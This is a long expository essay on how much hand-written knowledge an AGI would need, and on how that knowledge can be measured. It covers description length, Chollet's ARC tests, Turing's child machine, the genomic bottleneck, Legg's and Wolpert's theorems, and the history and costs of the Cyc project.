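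Others thought the algorithm might not be missing. One commenter said the cortex seemed to do roughly what a transformer does, building a large model that predicts what comes next. If so, language models might lack counterparts to the parts of the brain below the cortex, and an AGI could be a language model with some additions. Another commenter pointed out that several quite different designs perform about as well as transformers but not much better, and concluded that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that all these designs might share a limitation, in which case their similar results would be little evidence of how a really different algorithm would perform.

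Some people also disputed Byrnes's hardware estimate. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each one corresponds to a single parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and takes up one byte, storing them would require 100 terabytes, far more than a gaming card can hold. The comparison is very rough, since nobody knows whether a connection in the brain is equivalent to one parameter. Even if it is right, an algorithm that needs a huge computer could still be short.

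One commenter raised a doubt closer to Hanson's. Byrnes had given founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year as an example of something people could do but AI could not yet. But founders rely on knowledge and organisations that other people had already built, and the commenter asked whether that effort should count too. Byrnes did not expect his AI to start with this knowledge. If it knew nothing about cryptocurrency, he wrote, it would spend a day reading about it and experimenting with the code, and would then understand it better than any human expert.

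## How can hand-written knowledge be measured?

Lenat counted concepts and heuristics, Yudkowsky counted insights, and Byrnes counted person-years of research. Nobody can convert between these units, so it is hard to tell whether Yudkowsky's ten insights would take more writing than Lenat's 250 heuristics. A count of what programmers wrote may also overstate what they needed to write, since a team may spend years typing in rules that a better learning program would have found in a day.

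### Lines, assertions, years and dollars

The simplest measure is the number of lines of source code, which shows roughly how much text people have to write and maintain. But the same job can take 10 lines in one programming language and 100 in another, and the count leaves out code the programmers borrowed. It also doesn't distinguish architecture from content, because a line describing glass counts the same as a line of the inference engine.

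The number of assertions in a knowledge base comes closer to measuring content, but it depends on how people organise what they write. Suppose 10 kinds of glass object can break on 5 kinds of hard surface. One person might enter 50 assertions, one for each combination. Another might enter one general rule, 10 assertions saying which things are glass objects and 5 saying which surfaces are hard. An inference engine can draw the same 50 conclusions from these 16 assertions. A larger knowledge base may therefore be more repetitive without containing more knowledge.

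Person-years are the number of people on a project multiplied by the years they worked. They include work that leaves no text behind, such as interviewing an expert or throwing out a rule that failed. This makes them a poor guide to what a second team would need, since it wouldn't have to repeat the first team's mistakes. It is also unclear whose time to count. Someone an AI company pays to label pictures of broken glass works for the company, unlike a novelist who describes a broken glass. But the labels are human-made data rather than hand-coded knowledge, so the labellers' time belongs in a separate total.

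Cost per unit of subject matter is a project's total cost divided by the number of assertions, textbook pages or exam questions it covers. A company can use it to compare two subjects and roughly estimate the cost of a third. But the result depends heavily on the unit. In an invented example, a project spends $1 million on 100,000 assertions, or $10 each. If the system only ever uses a fifth of them, the cost is $50 per assertion used. Teams may also start with the easy material, in which case early costs will underestimate the cost of the rest.

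### Moving a game program

Researchers can also measure hand-written knowledge by changing the system. In an ablation, they remove one part and see how much worse the system does. They can also port the system to a new subject and measure how much work that takes.

A hypothetical program plays draughts. Its search code looks ahead through possible moves, its rules code lists the legal moves and detects a win, and its strategy code estimates how good a position is. The complete program wins 80% of its games against a fixed opponent. Its owners then adapt it to play Othello.

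| Part | Lines of code | Games won without it | Days to adapt it to Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 6,000 | 10% | 5 |
| Rules | 1,000 | 0% | 10 |
| Strategy | 3,000 | 70% | 85 |

The program cannot play without the rules. "Without search" means it looks only one move ahead, and "without strategy" means it only counts pieces.

Search is the largest part, with 60% of the lines of code. The rules matter most in the ablation, although they are the shortest part. Strategy seems almost unimportant in the ablation, but it takes 85 of the 100 days of porting.

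Removing the strategy does little harm because a program that looks far ahead can find many of the same dangers without it. On a slower computer that allowed only three moves of search, the strategy might matter much more. So an ablation measures what a part adds to the other parts, rather than how much knowledge it contains. The losses from separate ablations also can't be added to give a meaningful total, because they sum to 160 percentage points when the program could lose at most 80.

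The search code needs little work because it can handle any list of legal moves, but the strategy needs a lot because good play is different in the two games. Having more pieces usually helps in draughts, while an Othello player with many discs early on is often in trouble, so someone has to work out what a good Othello position looks like and write it down.

The work needed to port a program to a new subject is the most relevant of these measures to the dispute over AGI, since a small team could not do 85 days of work again for every subject. But the amount of work depends on which subject is chosen. Moving the program to draughts on a larger board might take a week. It also depends on whether a person has to supply the strategy. If the program learned the strategy through self-play, the move to Othello would take 15 days of human work plus some computer time.

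### The shortest description

Description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces an object, depends less on how anyone happens to write. To measure the content that a particular task needs, one can treat the general learner as given and count only what has to be added. If L is the learner and S is a program that does the task well enough, the domain content is

H(S | L)

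which is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can use L. If the learner also has data D, the remaining content is H(S | L, D), and the difference between the two is what the data can supply.

People would have to specify the rules of draughts, but if L could learn good strategy through self-play, the rest of the description might be only an instruction to practise for a certain number of games. The 3,000 lines of strategy would then add almost nothing to the description length, even if people had spent months writing them. This makes description length useful for measuring how much people must write, but it ignores running time, so a description can be very short even if the practice would take a thousand years.

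Nobody can calculate H(S | L) exactly. To show that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one, but some run forever, and no general method can tell which of those still running will eventually stop with the right answer. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no computable function can even stay within a fixed error of the true length. The length of any working program is still an upper limit, because the shortest one cannot be longer.

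The length also depends on the programming language, since a language could include a one-word command that prints a complete draughts strategy. Changing the language changes any description length by at most a fixed amount, so theorists often ignore the effect. Gurevich points out that this amount can be enormous, which matters when dividing one length by another. In his example, lengths of 1 and 100 give a ratio of 0.01, but in a language that adds a million bits to both, the ratio is almost 1. He accepts that one could, in principle, always use the same language, chosen because it has little built-in knowledge.

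In practice, researchers measure how well a learner can compress data. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives an example in which Alice and Bob both have 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits, but only Alice knows which digit each picture shows. They agree on a learning program. Alice sends the first few answers in full, at about 3.3 bits each, and both train the program on them. The program then predicts the next answers, and Alice sends only what Bob needs to correct the predictions. An answer takes 1 bit to send if the program gave it a probability of one half, and almost none if the probability was close to 1. They retrain the program as they go, so Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice without her sending it.

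This method, called prequential coding, encoded all the answers in 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 bits without a model. Storing the adjustable numbers of another network for the same task took more than 8.6 million bits, so the file size of a trained model can greatly overstate how much it has learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the method to estimate the description length of the trained model alone, by counting only the bits above the level at which the number of bits per answer settles.

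Most of this content comes from human-made data, since people labelled the digits. The 4,100 bits don't include the part that people wrote, which is the learning program that Alice and Bob agreed on. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that the program's length has to be added to get a limit on the whole description. The compressed size of its source code, including any libraries it used, would give an upper limit on that length.

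A cruder method is to compare the length of two programs with that of one program that does both jobs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests for AI, used this method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to check that the small puzzle games in its latest test were different enough. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. This rule is lenient. If the separate programs had 1,000 lines each, it would flag the games only if one program could solve both in 1,000 lines or fewer, with no extra lines for the second game.

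### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, used description lengths to define intelligence itself. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected that developers could "buy" as much skill as they liked by adding hand-written knowledge or training data. A program that simply looked up the most similar situation in its memory could master any video game if it had enough recorded play, and would still be useless at anything else. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its priors and experience. In a slightly simplified notation, his formula is

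I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the skill the system has to reach on a task and ω is the value someone places on reaching it. C is a course of training that gets the system there, p(C) is the probability of that course, and Σ means that one adds up the results for all such courses. The other three terms are fractions of the description length of S, which for Chollet is the shortest program with the required skill:

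- P, the priors, is the part of S that the system already contains before training: [H(S) − H(S | L)] / H(S), where L is the untrained system.
- E, the experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, added up step by step.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the part of S that one would still have to specify given the untrained system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

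In words, a system is intelligent if it reaches useful levels of skill on tasks that differ from its training, and needs little information about those tasks to do so.

Suppose two programs reach the same skill at a card game, and set ω, θ and p(C) to 1. The first starts with little knowledge of the game (P = 0.1), learns from practice (E = 0.6) and faces a difficulty of 0.35, so it scores 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5. The second program's programmers wrote in most of the strategy (P = 0.8), leaving less to learn (E = 0.2) and a difficulty of only 0.1, so it scores 0.1 / 1 = 0.1. These numbers are invented, but they show that hand-written knowledge can lower a system's score in two ways, by increasing P and by reducing the difficulty.

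But P does not depend on who supplied the knowledge. A language model trained on hundreds of books about the card game would also start with a high P, even though its programmers typed in none of the strategy. So we can't use Chollet's formula to determine how much people have to write by hand.

Chollet's idea of testing systems on tasks their developers did not anticipate is more useful for measuring hand-written knowledge. If an engineer studies a type of IQ puzzle and writes a program to solve it, the engineer has done the thinking. Chollet therefore asks how well a system handles situations that neither it nor its developers have met before, an ability he calls developer-aware generalisation. His test, ARC, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees about three examples of how one grid turns into another and has to do the same to a new grid. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles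 private. He thought measuring prior knowledge in full was generally impractical, so he tried to make the puzzles require only knowledge that people have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist.

It has become harder to find tasks that developers have not anticipated. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, in its reasoning, correctly used the numbers that ARC assigns to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor this numbering. The ARC Prize Foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material. Developers can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and train on the results.

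The games in *ARC-AGI-3* come without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a player needs. A system that takes 100 actions where a good human player takes 10 has an efficiency of one tenth, which the foundation squares to give a score of 1%. This score is much easier to calculate than Chollet's formula, but it leaves out priors and relies on the choice of games to control for them.

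The foundation also ran, in effect, an ablation and a porting test. Researchers wrote harnesses, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, with three of the public games in mind, and then tried them on the full public set. On a version of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation keeps hand-made harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who prepared it.

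Others have used or criticised the definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. This supports Chollet's complaint that scores alone hide a lot, though the survey measured efficiency by cost, which is not in his formula. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

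*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that Chollet's definition assumes a constant rate of learning. The objection is only partly right, because his formula adds up all the experience a system needs, however unevenly it learns. But the choice of skill level can change how systems rank, because a system that learns the basics quickly and then stalls will look better at a low level than at a high one.

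### Knowledge hidden in the representation

Programmers can put knowledge into a system without stating it in a rule, as Lenat did with AM's Lisp functions. A draughts program might store only the 32 squares that pieces can use, and link each one to its diagonal neighbours. This code contains no advice about strategy, but it saves a learner from discovering which squares matter and how they connect. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) describes a similar effect in a standard theory of learning, where the learner's prior knowledge lies in the range of hypotheses that someone chose for it.

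In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) tried to measure such choices in bits. They started with a wide range of models that fit the training data, and estimated what fraction would also do well on new examples. If only one in 1,024 did, a designer would have to supply 10 bits of guidance to pick out a good one. For the handwritten digits, the designer had to supply 2,568 bits when the models came from a very broad family of mathematical functions, but only 37.6 bits when they were neural networks. Choosing neural networks therefore supplied about 2,530 of the 2,568 bits. On Omniglot, where a system has to recognise an unfamiliar character from a single example, the same choice reduced the figure only from 2,857 to about 1,926 bits.

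These estimates are rough because good models were so rare that the researchers had to extrapolate from the errors of worse ones. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) used an earlier method and gave an upper limit of about 15 quadrillion bits for the same digits. Part of the gap arises because the two methods considered different ranges of possible models, so a figure in bits means little unless we know which models the designer was choosing from.

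Programmers could also test for hidden knowledge by shuffling the squares of the board in the same way in every game. A learner would still receive all the information, but related squares would no longer be next to each other. If it then needed far more practice to play equally well, the original layout had been helping it learn.

### Code written by an AI

Suppose the owners of the draughts program ask a language model for the Othello strategy, and it writes 3,000 lines in an hour. The line count and the result of an ablation would be the same as if a person had written the code. But the porting time might fall from 100 days to little more than the 15 needed for search and rules. Person-years and porting times from before such tools existed are therefore poor guides to what a project would need now.

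No person wrote the 3,000 lines, so they are not hand-coded knowledge. Only a record of how the model produced the code could show whether the strategy came from human-made data or from the model's own practice games.

Conditional description length is one way to measure the human contribution. If the language model is the given learner L, people only had to supply the request and any corrections. This is a reasonable measure for a company that already has the model. But to measure how much people must write to build an AGI from nothing, the count must also include the code they wrote to create and train the model.

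Correcting an AI's code can also take longer than writing the request. If a programmer has to read and test every line, the project may need nearly as many person-years as before, even though the AI wrote all the code. The share of code that an AI writes can therefore overstate how much of the work it has taken over.

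## How small could the hand-written part be?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated how long it would take to write an intelligent machine by hand. His target was a machine that could pass what people now call the Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that the machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes. That is half of what he thought the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day himself, so a team of sixty could fill the storage in about fifty years:

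60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 billion digits

The calculation assumes no days off and no mistakes. With 250 working days a year, the job would take about 67 years and 4,000 person-years of labor, which a large company could afford. The bigger problem is that the workers would have to know what to write.

### A child instead of an adult

Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed that programmers write only what a mind has at birth and leave the rest to education and other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Teaching the machine would then take about as much work as teaching a human child.

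Turing did not expect the first child machine to be any good. Experimenters would try to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because a person who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix. So the final program might be short even if the experimenters had thrown away dozens of earlier ones.

Turing also saw that the teacher needs a fast way to get knowledge into the machine. Each reward or punishment carries about one bit, so supplying a billion bits with these alone, at one signal per second, would take almost 32 years without a break. He therefore wanted the teacher to give instructions in some language as well.

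Turing left open how much the child machine should start with. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logic built in, with definitions and propositions taking up most of its storage. The second design is close to what Lenat later attempted with Cyc. Turing had little evidence for either design. He had taught one simple machine a few things, but he thought his teaching methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

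### The size of the genome

Biology provides a rough limit on how much information a child starts with. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each has four possibilities and so takes two bits to record, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the capacity of an old compact disc. The genome covers the rest of the body as well as the brain, and some of it may do nothing.

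A complete list of the brain's connections would be far too long to fit in the genome. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador assumed 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each. Identifying one of these neurons takes about 37 bits, so the list would need 3.7 quadrillion bits, roughly 600,000 times as many as the genome contains. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome has room to list them all. The human genome must instead contain rules for growing connections. A rule can be short, since "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to lay out a grid of any size.

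So programmers wouldn't have to specify each of a brain's connections. The genome is weaker evidence about how much they would have to write by hand, for several reasons.

At 40 characters a line, the genome's 775 megabytes would fill about 19 million lines, which Turing's sixty workers would need more than 280 years to write by hand. The same space could hold about 97 million assertions of eight bytes each, so the genome's size doesn't rule out an inborn knowledge base on the scale that Lenat had in mind. A better reason to doubt one is that nobody is born knowing that employers pay wages, and such knowledge had no opportunity to evolve.

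The genome also has no effect without a cell to read it. *Constructive connectomics* puts the limit at what the fertilised egg contains, which includes chemical marks and other information outside the DNA sequence. Building a brain from that egg then relies heavily on chemistry. The genome is in effect a program in a language that no computer runs, and nobody knows how long a translation would be. It could be much shorter than the genome, because it could omit the instructions for building a liver, or much longer, because programmers might have to write code for processes that chemistry carries out without instructions in the genome.

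A short program can be very hard to find. The human genome, for example, took hundreds of millions of years of selection among an enormous number of animals.

### What is already in the notebook?

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Deer mice of different species dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Even when animals learn, they often start with some of the structure. A rat pup forms a map of its surroundings the first time it explores outside the nest, which suggests that it inherits the ability to make maps and learns only what goes on them.

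He calls the gap between the small genome and the large brain the genomic bottleneck, and thinks it may be an advantage. The genome could not store a separate solution to every problem, so evolution had to find general rules that worked in many parts of the brain. On this view, training an artificial neural network has to replace both evolution and childhood learning, so comparing the network's millions of examples with the few that a child needs is misleading.

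All the inborn knowledge fits on a compact disc, which helps Yudkowsky's side. But his side still has to explain where a programmer who starts with a blank learner would get that knowledge, which took evolution a very long time to collect.

Zador and three colleagues later tested whether a small "genome" could produce a working network (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). The genome was a small network that generated the connections of a large one. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros. Given the labels of two neurons, the small network returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, used the small one to rebuild the large one, and repeated the cycle. They then measured how well the rebuilt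 network performed the task without more training.

| Task | How many times smaller the "genome" was | Accuracy when rebuilt | Accuracy of a normally trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92 | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would have scored 10%. On the video game BeamRider, the rebuilt network played almost as well as a fully trained one, even with a genome about 3,500 times smaller. On the harder task of controlling a simulated cheetah's legs, Shuvaev and colleagues reported excellent results with a genome about one fifth the size of the network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar result for recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves. Networks that passed through a bottleneck performed as well as directly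 trained ones and were far easier to compress.

There was less support for the idea that a bottleneck produces more general rules. The network for photographs started with higher accuracy but then learned no faster than an ordinary one at the same level. The network for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. But what the small network had extracted from photographs helped with house numbers as much as the full set of connections did, and the compressed cheetah adapted more quickly to stronger gravity.

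The smallest genome for digits contained only 613 numbers, but nobody could have written them by hand. The researchers obtained them by training on thousands of pictures that people had labelled. The experiments show that a capable network can have a short description, but in these cases finding it took a lot of learning.

### A sequence that defeats any predictor

Some theoretical results seem to set a minimum on how complicated an intelligent program must be. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved one of them in 2006. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considered programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and predict the next symbol. A program can learn a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. He gave the programs unlimited time, memory and data, and asked how complex a program must be if it can learn every sequence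 with a description length of up to n bits. The answer is

H(p) > n − c

where H(p) is the description length of the predictor p, and c is a constant that does not depend on p or n. A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

The proof constructs an infinite sequence that the predictor p always gets wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of what p predicts from the symbols before it. Suppose p predicts 0 at the start and after that always predicts that the last symbol will repeat. The sequence is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which a child could continue. Someone could add a rule for alternating symbols, but the same construction would produce another sequence that the new predictor always gets wrong.

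A program can produce the defeating sequence using only a copy of p and a short instruction to reverse its answers, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. But p never learns this sequence. If p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, this one must have a complexity of more than n bits, so p's own complexity must be nearly n bits or more.

Legg concluded that powerful predictors are necessarily complex, so there could be no elegant general theory of how to build one. He added that beyond a certain complexity, which he put at around 1,000 bits, nobody could prove that a predictor was powerful, even if it was, so developers would have to rely on experiments. This seems to count against the idea that a few insights could be enough.

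But the theorem is about a predictor that succeeds on every sequence in the range, and people cannot do that either. If a computer could simulate a person's predictions, the same method would produce a sequence that the person would fail to predict. An AGI only has to do about as well as people on the tasks people do.

A simple predictor can learn many sequences that are much more complex than itself. One that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about a sequence that starts with a million random symbols and then contains only zeros. A slightly better one can learn any sequence that repeats a block, however long and complicated the block is.

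Sequences that require a complex predictor also take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg showed that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, with at most a limited number of exceptions near the beginning. For the hundredth symbol, the limit is more than 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second. It is hard to think of a real task whose pattern takes more computation than that.

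This reply is incomplete because the short predictor works by trying an astronomical number of programs. A sequence that takes little more than a second per symbol to produce can defeat a predictor that has to answer in a second. Legg noted that versions of his theorem also hold when complexity includes running time. So the worst case could matter in practice if an opponent has a copy of the program and wants it to fail. The theorem has little bearing on how hard it is to learn about falling glasses, though, because they do not fall in whatever way the observer least expects.

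### Does every subject need its own learner?

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, seem to create a different problem. Suppose a learner has seen a wine glass, a tumbler and a jar fall and break, and has to predict what a vase will do. The vase breaks in one possible world and survives in another. If both worlds are equally likely, the first three objects provide no information about the fourth, and no learner can predict the outcome better than a coin toss. In general, if every possible pattern is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on cases they have not seen.

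Some researchers have taken this to mean that each subject needs its own specially designed learner. If so, programmers would have to write one for chemistry, another for law and another for washing dishes, and the hand-written part could be enormous.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) replied in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that data from different real subjects usually compresses well, which gives a learner that prefers simple patterns an advantage in all of them. By contrast, almost all possible data sets look like random noise, and fewer than one in a million could be compressed by even 21 bits.

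They found this preference in networks that nobody had designed for the task. In one experiment, they took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays, turned each entry into a pixel, and gave the resulting pictures to a network built for computer vision. The network predicted well even though the pictures didn't resemble natural images and neighbouring pixels had no particular connection. In another, they generated short sequences with copies of the language model GPT-2 whose adjustable numbers were still random. Simple sequences came up far more often than they would by chance, so the preference was present before any training.

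Even choosing a different learner for each subject may not require much writing. Goldblum and colleagues imagined a program that picks the best of 100 million designs by testing them on 20,000 examples. They calculated that, with a probability of more than 99%, the winner's accuracy on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on the test. Specifying one of 100 million designs takes only about 27 bits. They also pointed to a strong vision model that fits into 280 characters of code. The 280 characters don't include PyTorch, the large hand-written software library that the code relies on. But programmers don't have to write PyTorch again for each subject, because it is useful for far more than vision.

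Wolpert had already considered such replies. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he accepted that real problems are not a random selection from all possible ones, but pointed out that this fact alone is not enough to choose a learner, because the learner has to suit the problems that occur. A preference for short programs is an assumption about those problems, and for every possible world where it helps there is another where it hurts. He gave the example of a scientist who tests several methods and then deliberately uses the one that did worst. Nobody can prove that this is a bad idea without assuming something about the world. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that a learner can have a guarantee relative to the range of patterns it considers, but not a guarantee that it will do well whatever happens.

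Wolpert is right that the assumption needs support from outside the theorems, and Goldblum and colleagues supply some by showing that many real datasets are compressible. The dispute between Lenat and Yudkowsky depends on how long the assumption takes to write down and whether it changes from subject to subject. A general preference for simplicity can be written down briefly and seems to work for many subjects. Hand-written rules have the same problem, since a rule that glass breaks would be just as useless if the next glass bounced.

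A learner that prefers simple patterns still won't necessarily find them quickly, or from only a few examples. Boopathy and colleagues estimated that choosing neural networks helped much less with recognising an unfamiliar character from one example than with recognising handwritten digits. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledged that transformers fail on some simple problems that require repeating a step many times. Some subjects may therefore need a special design, though the theorems give no reason to think that most do.

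### How much of the complexity must people write?

Legg's theorem applies to the whole predictor at the moment it meets a new sequence, including everything it has already learned. If L is the program that people wrote, D is everything it has received in training and S is the finished system, then

H(S) ≤ H(L) + H(D) + c

Here D includes any random numbers used in training and the instruction to stop. If S must be complex, L or D must be complex too, but L can be simple if D is complex. Suppose the finished machine needs a billion bits, as Turing thought, and none of them are redundant. If people write 10 million bits of program, the other 990 million can come from books, lessons and experience.

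The inequality seems to leave little for a machine to discover by itself. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, learned from the rules of each game and a training program, both of which are short. By this measure, the finished system contains hardly more information than they do, no matter how many games it played. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses what training achieved, because the resulting network is large and plays better than any person. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out good play from the rules at once, but everyone else has to do the calculations or learn from someone who has. The paper proposes measuring epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. By that measure, computation can create information that was not in the rules. A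 short program could therefore produce a great deal of useful content that nobody wrote and no human-made data contained.

Theory sets almost no minimum for L. Legg's short predictor can learn any sequence that a computer could produce in a reasonable time, and a programmer could probably describe it in a page. But after 100 symbols, it would need about 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one. A learner fast enough to be practical would take more than a page to write, and these theorems don't establish how much more. Lenat's heuristics were one way to avoid a hopeless search, and a better learning algorithm might avoid it with much less hand-written code.

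## What did writing knowledge by hand achieve, and at what cost?

Theory doesn't settle how much people must write, but the Cyc project shows what happened when they wrote a great deal. Over four decades, it produced about 30 million assertions and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years, according to Liu's 2025 history, *Cyc*. Lenat's company, Cycorp, found paying customers for the result, but Cyc never became able to read and learn for itself.

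### How Cyc stores and uses a fact

People enter assertions into Cyc in a formal language called CycL. It consists mainly of terms, which stand for things or kinds of things, and relations between them. In a simplified version of the notation, an accident in a kitchen might look like this:

| Assertion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (isa Glass7 WineGlass) | Glass7 is a wine glass. |
| (genls WineGlass GlassObject) | Wine glasses are glass objects. |
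| (isa Fall3 Falling) | Fall3 is a fall. |
| (thingFalling Fall3 Glass7) | Glass7 is the thing that fell. |
| (landsOn Fall3 Floor2) | It landed on Floor2. |
| (isa Floor2 HardSurface) | Floor2 is a hard surface. |

The fall has its own term, so people can add details later, such as who dropped the glass and when. This makes CycL flexible, but expressing a short English sentence can take several assertions.

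A rule contains variables, which CycL marks with a question mark. The rule about glass would be that if ?X is a glass object, ?X falls and lands on ?S, and ?S is a hard surface, then ?X breaks.

Most rules in Cyc are true only by default. The developers originally gave each assertion a number for its certainty, but Lenat (1995) explained in *CYC* that this becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The developers switched to treating assertions as true unless there was a good argument against them. Suppose Cyc also has a rule that toughened glass survives a fall. If Glass7 is toughened, Cyc has an argument on each side, and another assertion can give the toughened-glass rule priority.

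Each assertion also belongs to one or more contexts, which are groups of assertions that share the same assumptions. For example, a released glass falls in a kitchen but floats in an orbiting space station. Cyc can store both assertions without contradiction because neither has to be true everywhere. Lenat's own example was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which is wrong in the context of heart surgery.

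Now suppose someone asks Cyc what broke, which in CycL is (breaks ?WHAT). The inference engine finds a rule that could supply an answer and tries to satisfy its conditions, a method called backward chaining:

1. The glass rule ends with "?X breaks", so the engine needs a value for ?X that meets the rule's conditions.
2. It finds a fall, Fall3, in which the thing falling was Glass7.
3. Glass7 is a wine glass, and wine glasses are glass objects, so Glass7 is a glass object.
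4. Glass7 landed on Floor2, which is a hard surface.
5. The engine finds no argument against the conclusion in this context, so it answers "Glass7" and can list these steps as its explanation.

Matching rules to assertions is easy with half a dozen assertions. With millions, each condition in a rule can match many of them, and each match can lead to more rules. Lenat gave up on finding every valid conclusion so that Cyc could be faster and use a more expressive language. The developers also wrote specialised engines for particular kinds of reasoning, such as working out which categories cannot overlap. Cyc had two such engines in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. Each engine posts its results in a shared workspace for the others to use. The most general engine was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and the developers turned it off in 2010.

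People wrote all of this code by hand too, so the number of assertions understates how much they wrote. In 1991, Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had argued that intelligent behaviour needed no sophisticated control structure that researchers had yet to discover. Cyc's many engines show that facts and one simple engine were not enough, but they don't refute that argument, since each engine may be ordinary.

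### How much knowledge was supposed to be enough?

In 1985 Lenat's Cyc team planned to encode about 400 encyclopedia articles, each of a different kind, by 1988, then copy and edit those encodings to cover 30,000 articles by 1993. They expected a paragraph to take about a day and the whole job to take 150 person-years. But the team decided that Cyc needed the knowledge encyclopedias leave out more, such as that you have to be awake to eat, and began writing that instead. Around 1990 they also rewrote much of the system and lost some of their earlier progress.

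Lenat's forecasts changed as the work went on:

| Year of forecast | Number of assertions or facts | What Cyc would then do | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1 million | Begin learning from text | Mid-1990s |
| 1991 | 10 million | Learn more easily by reading than from people typing | 1994 or 1995 |
| 2001 | 100 million | Match the knowledge of a typical person | 2007 |

The Cyc team did reach a million assertions by 1995, after about 100 person-years of work. Cyc had not started learning from text, but Lenat wrote that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high". By 2001 Cyc had 1.5 million assertions. Lenat expected at that point that volunteers on the Internet would enter 10 million more in 2002, and he thought that by 2011 Cyc would have learned everything that humanity collectively knows.

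In 2015, when Cyc had 15 million assertions, Lenat said it was 95% of the way to learning for itself. A year later he called it largely done, apart from specialised fields such as finance and cancer medicine. Cyc has since doubled in size, but in 2023 Lenat reported that people still checked every new assertion by hand.

These forecasts make it hard to blame the failure on a lack of money or patience. The project reached its original target almost on schedule and later passed the higher target implied by the 2015 estimate, without producing the promised result either time. The only figure in the table that Cyc has never reached is 100 million, but Lenat did not think Cyc needed to match a typical person before it could start reading.

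### What did an assertion cost?

Dividing the totals gives an average of about $6.70 per assertion. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, each assertion took about 8 minutes:

2,000 person-years × 2,000 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 30 million ≈ 8 minutes

At this rate, 100 million assertions would take about 6,700 person-years and cost $670 million, which a large technology company could afford.

The cost per assertion fell sharply over time. By 2002 the project had cost about $60 million and Cyc had roughly 1.5 million assertions, or about $40 each. The other $140 million paid for some 28.5 million more, at about $5 each. Liu estimates that the cost after 2015 was as low as 70 cents per assertion.

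The falling costs fit Lenat's prediction that new knowledge would become easier to add as Cyc grew. But Liu suggests a more ordinary explanation, that most of the later assertions may have come from customers' projects. Encoding a company's written rules is easier than working out what everybody knows about fruit. For Cycorp's database of terrorist groups, a specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour by filling in forms, or one every 36 seconds. The developers once estimated that a single rule of common sense took 80 minutes, including the time to get it out of somebody's head and test it.

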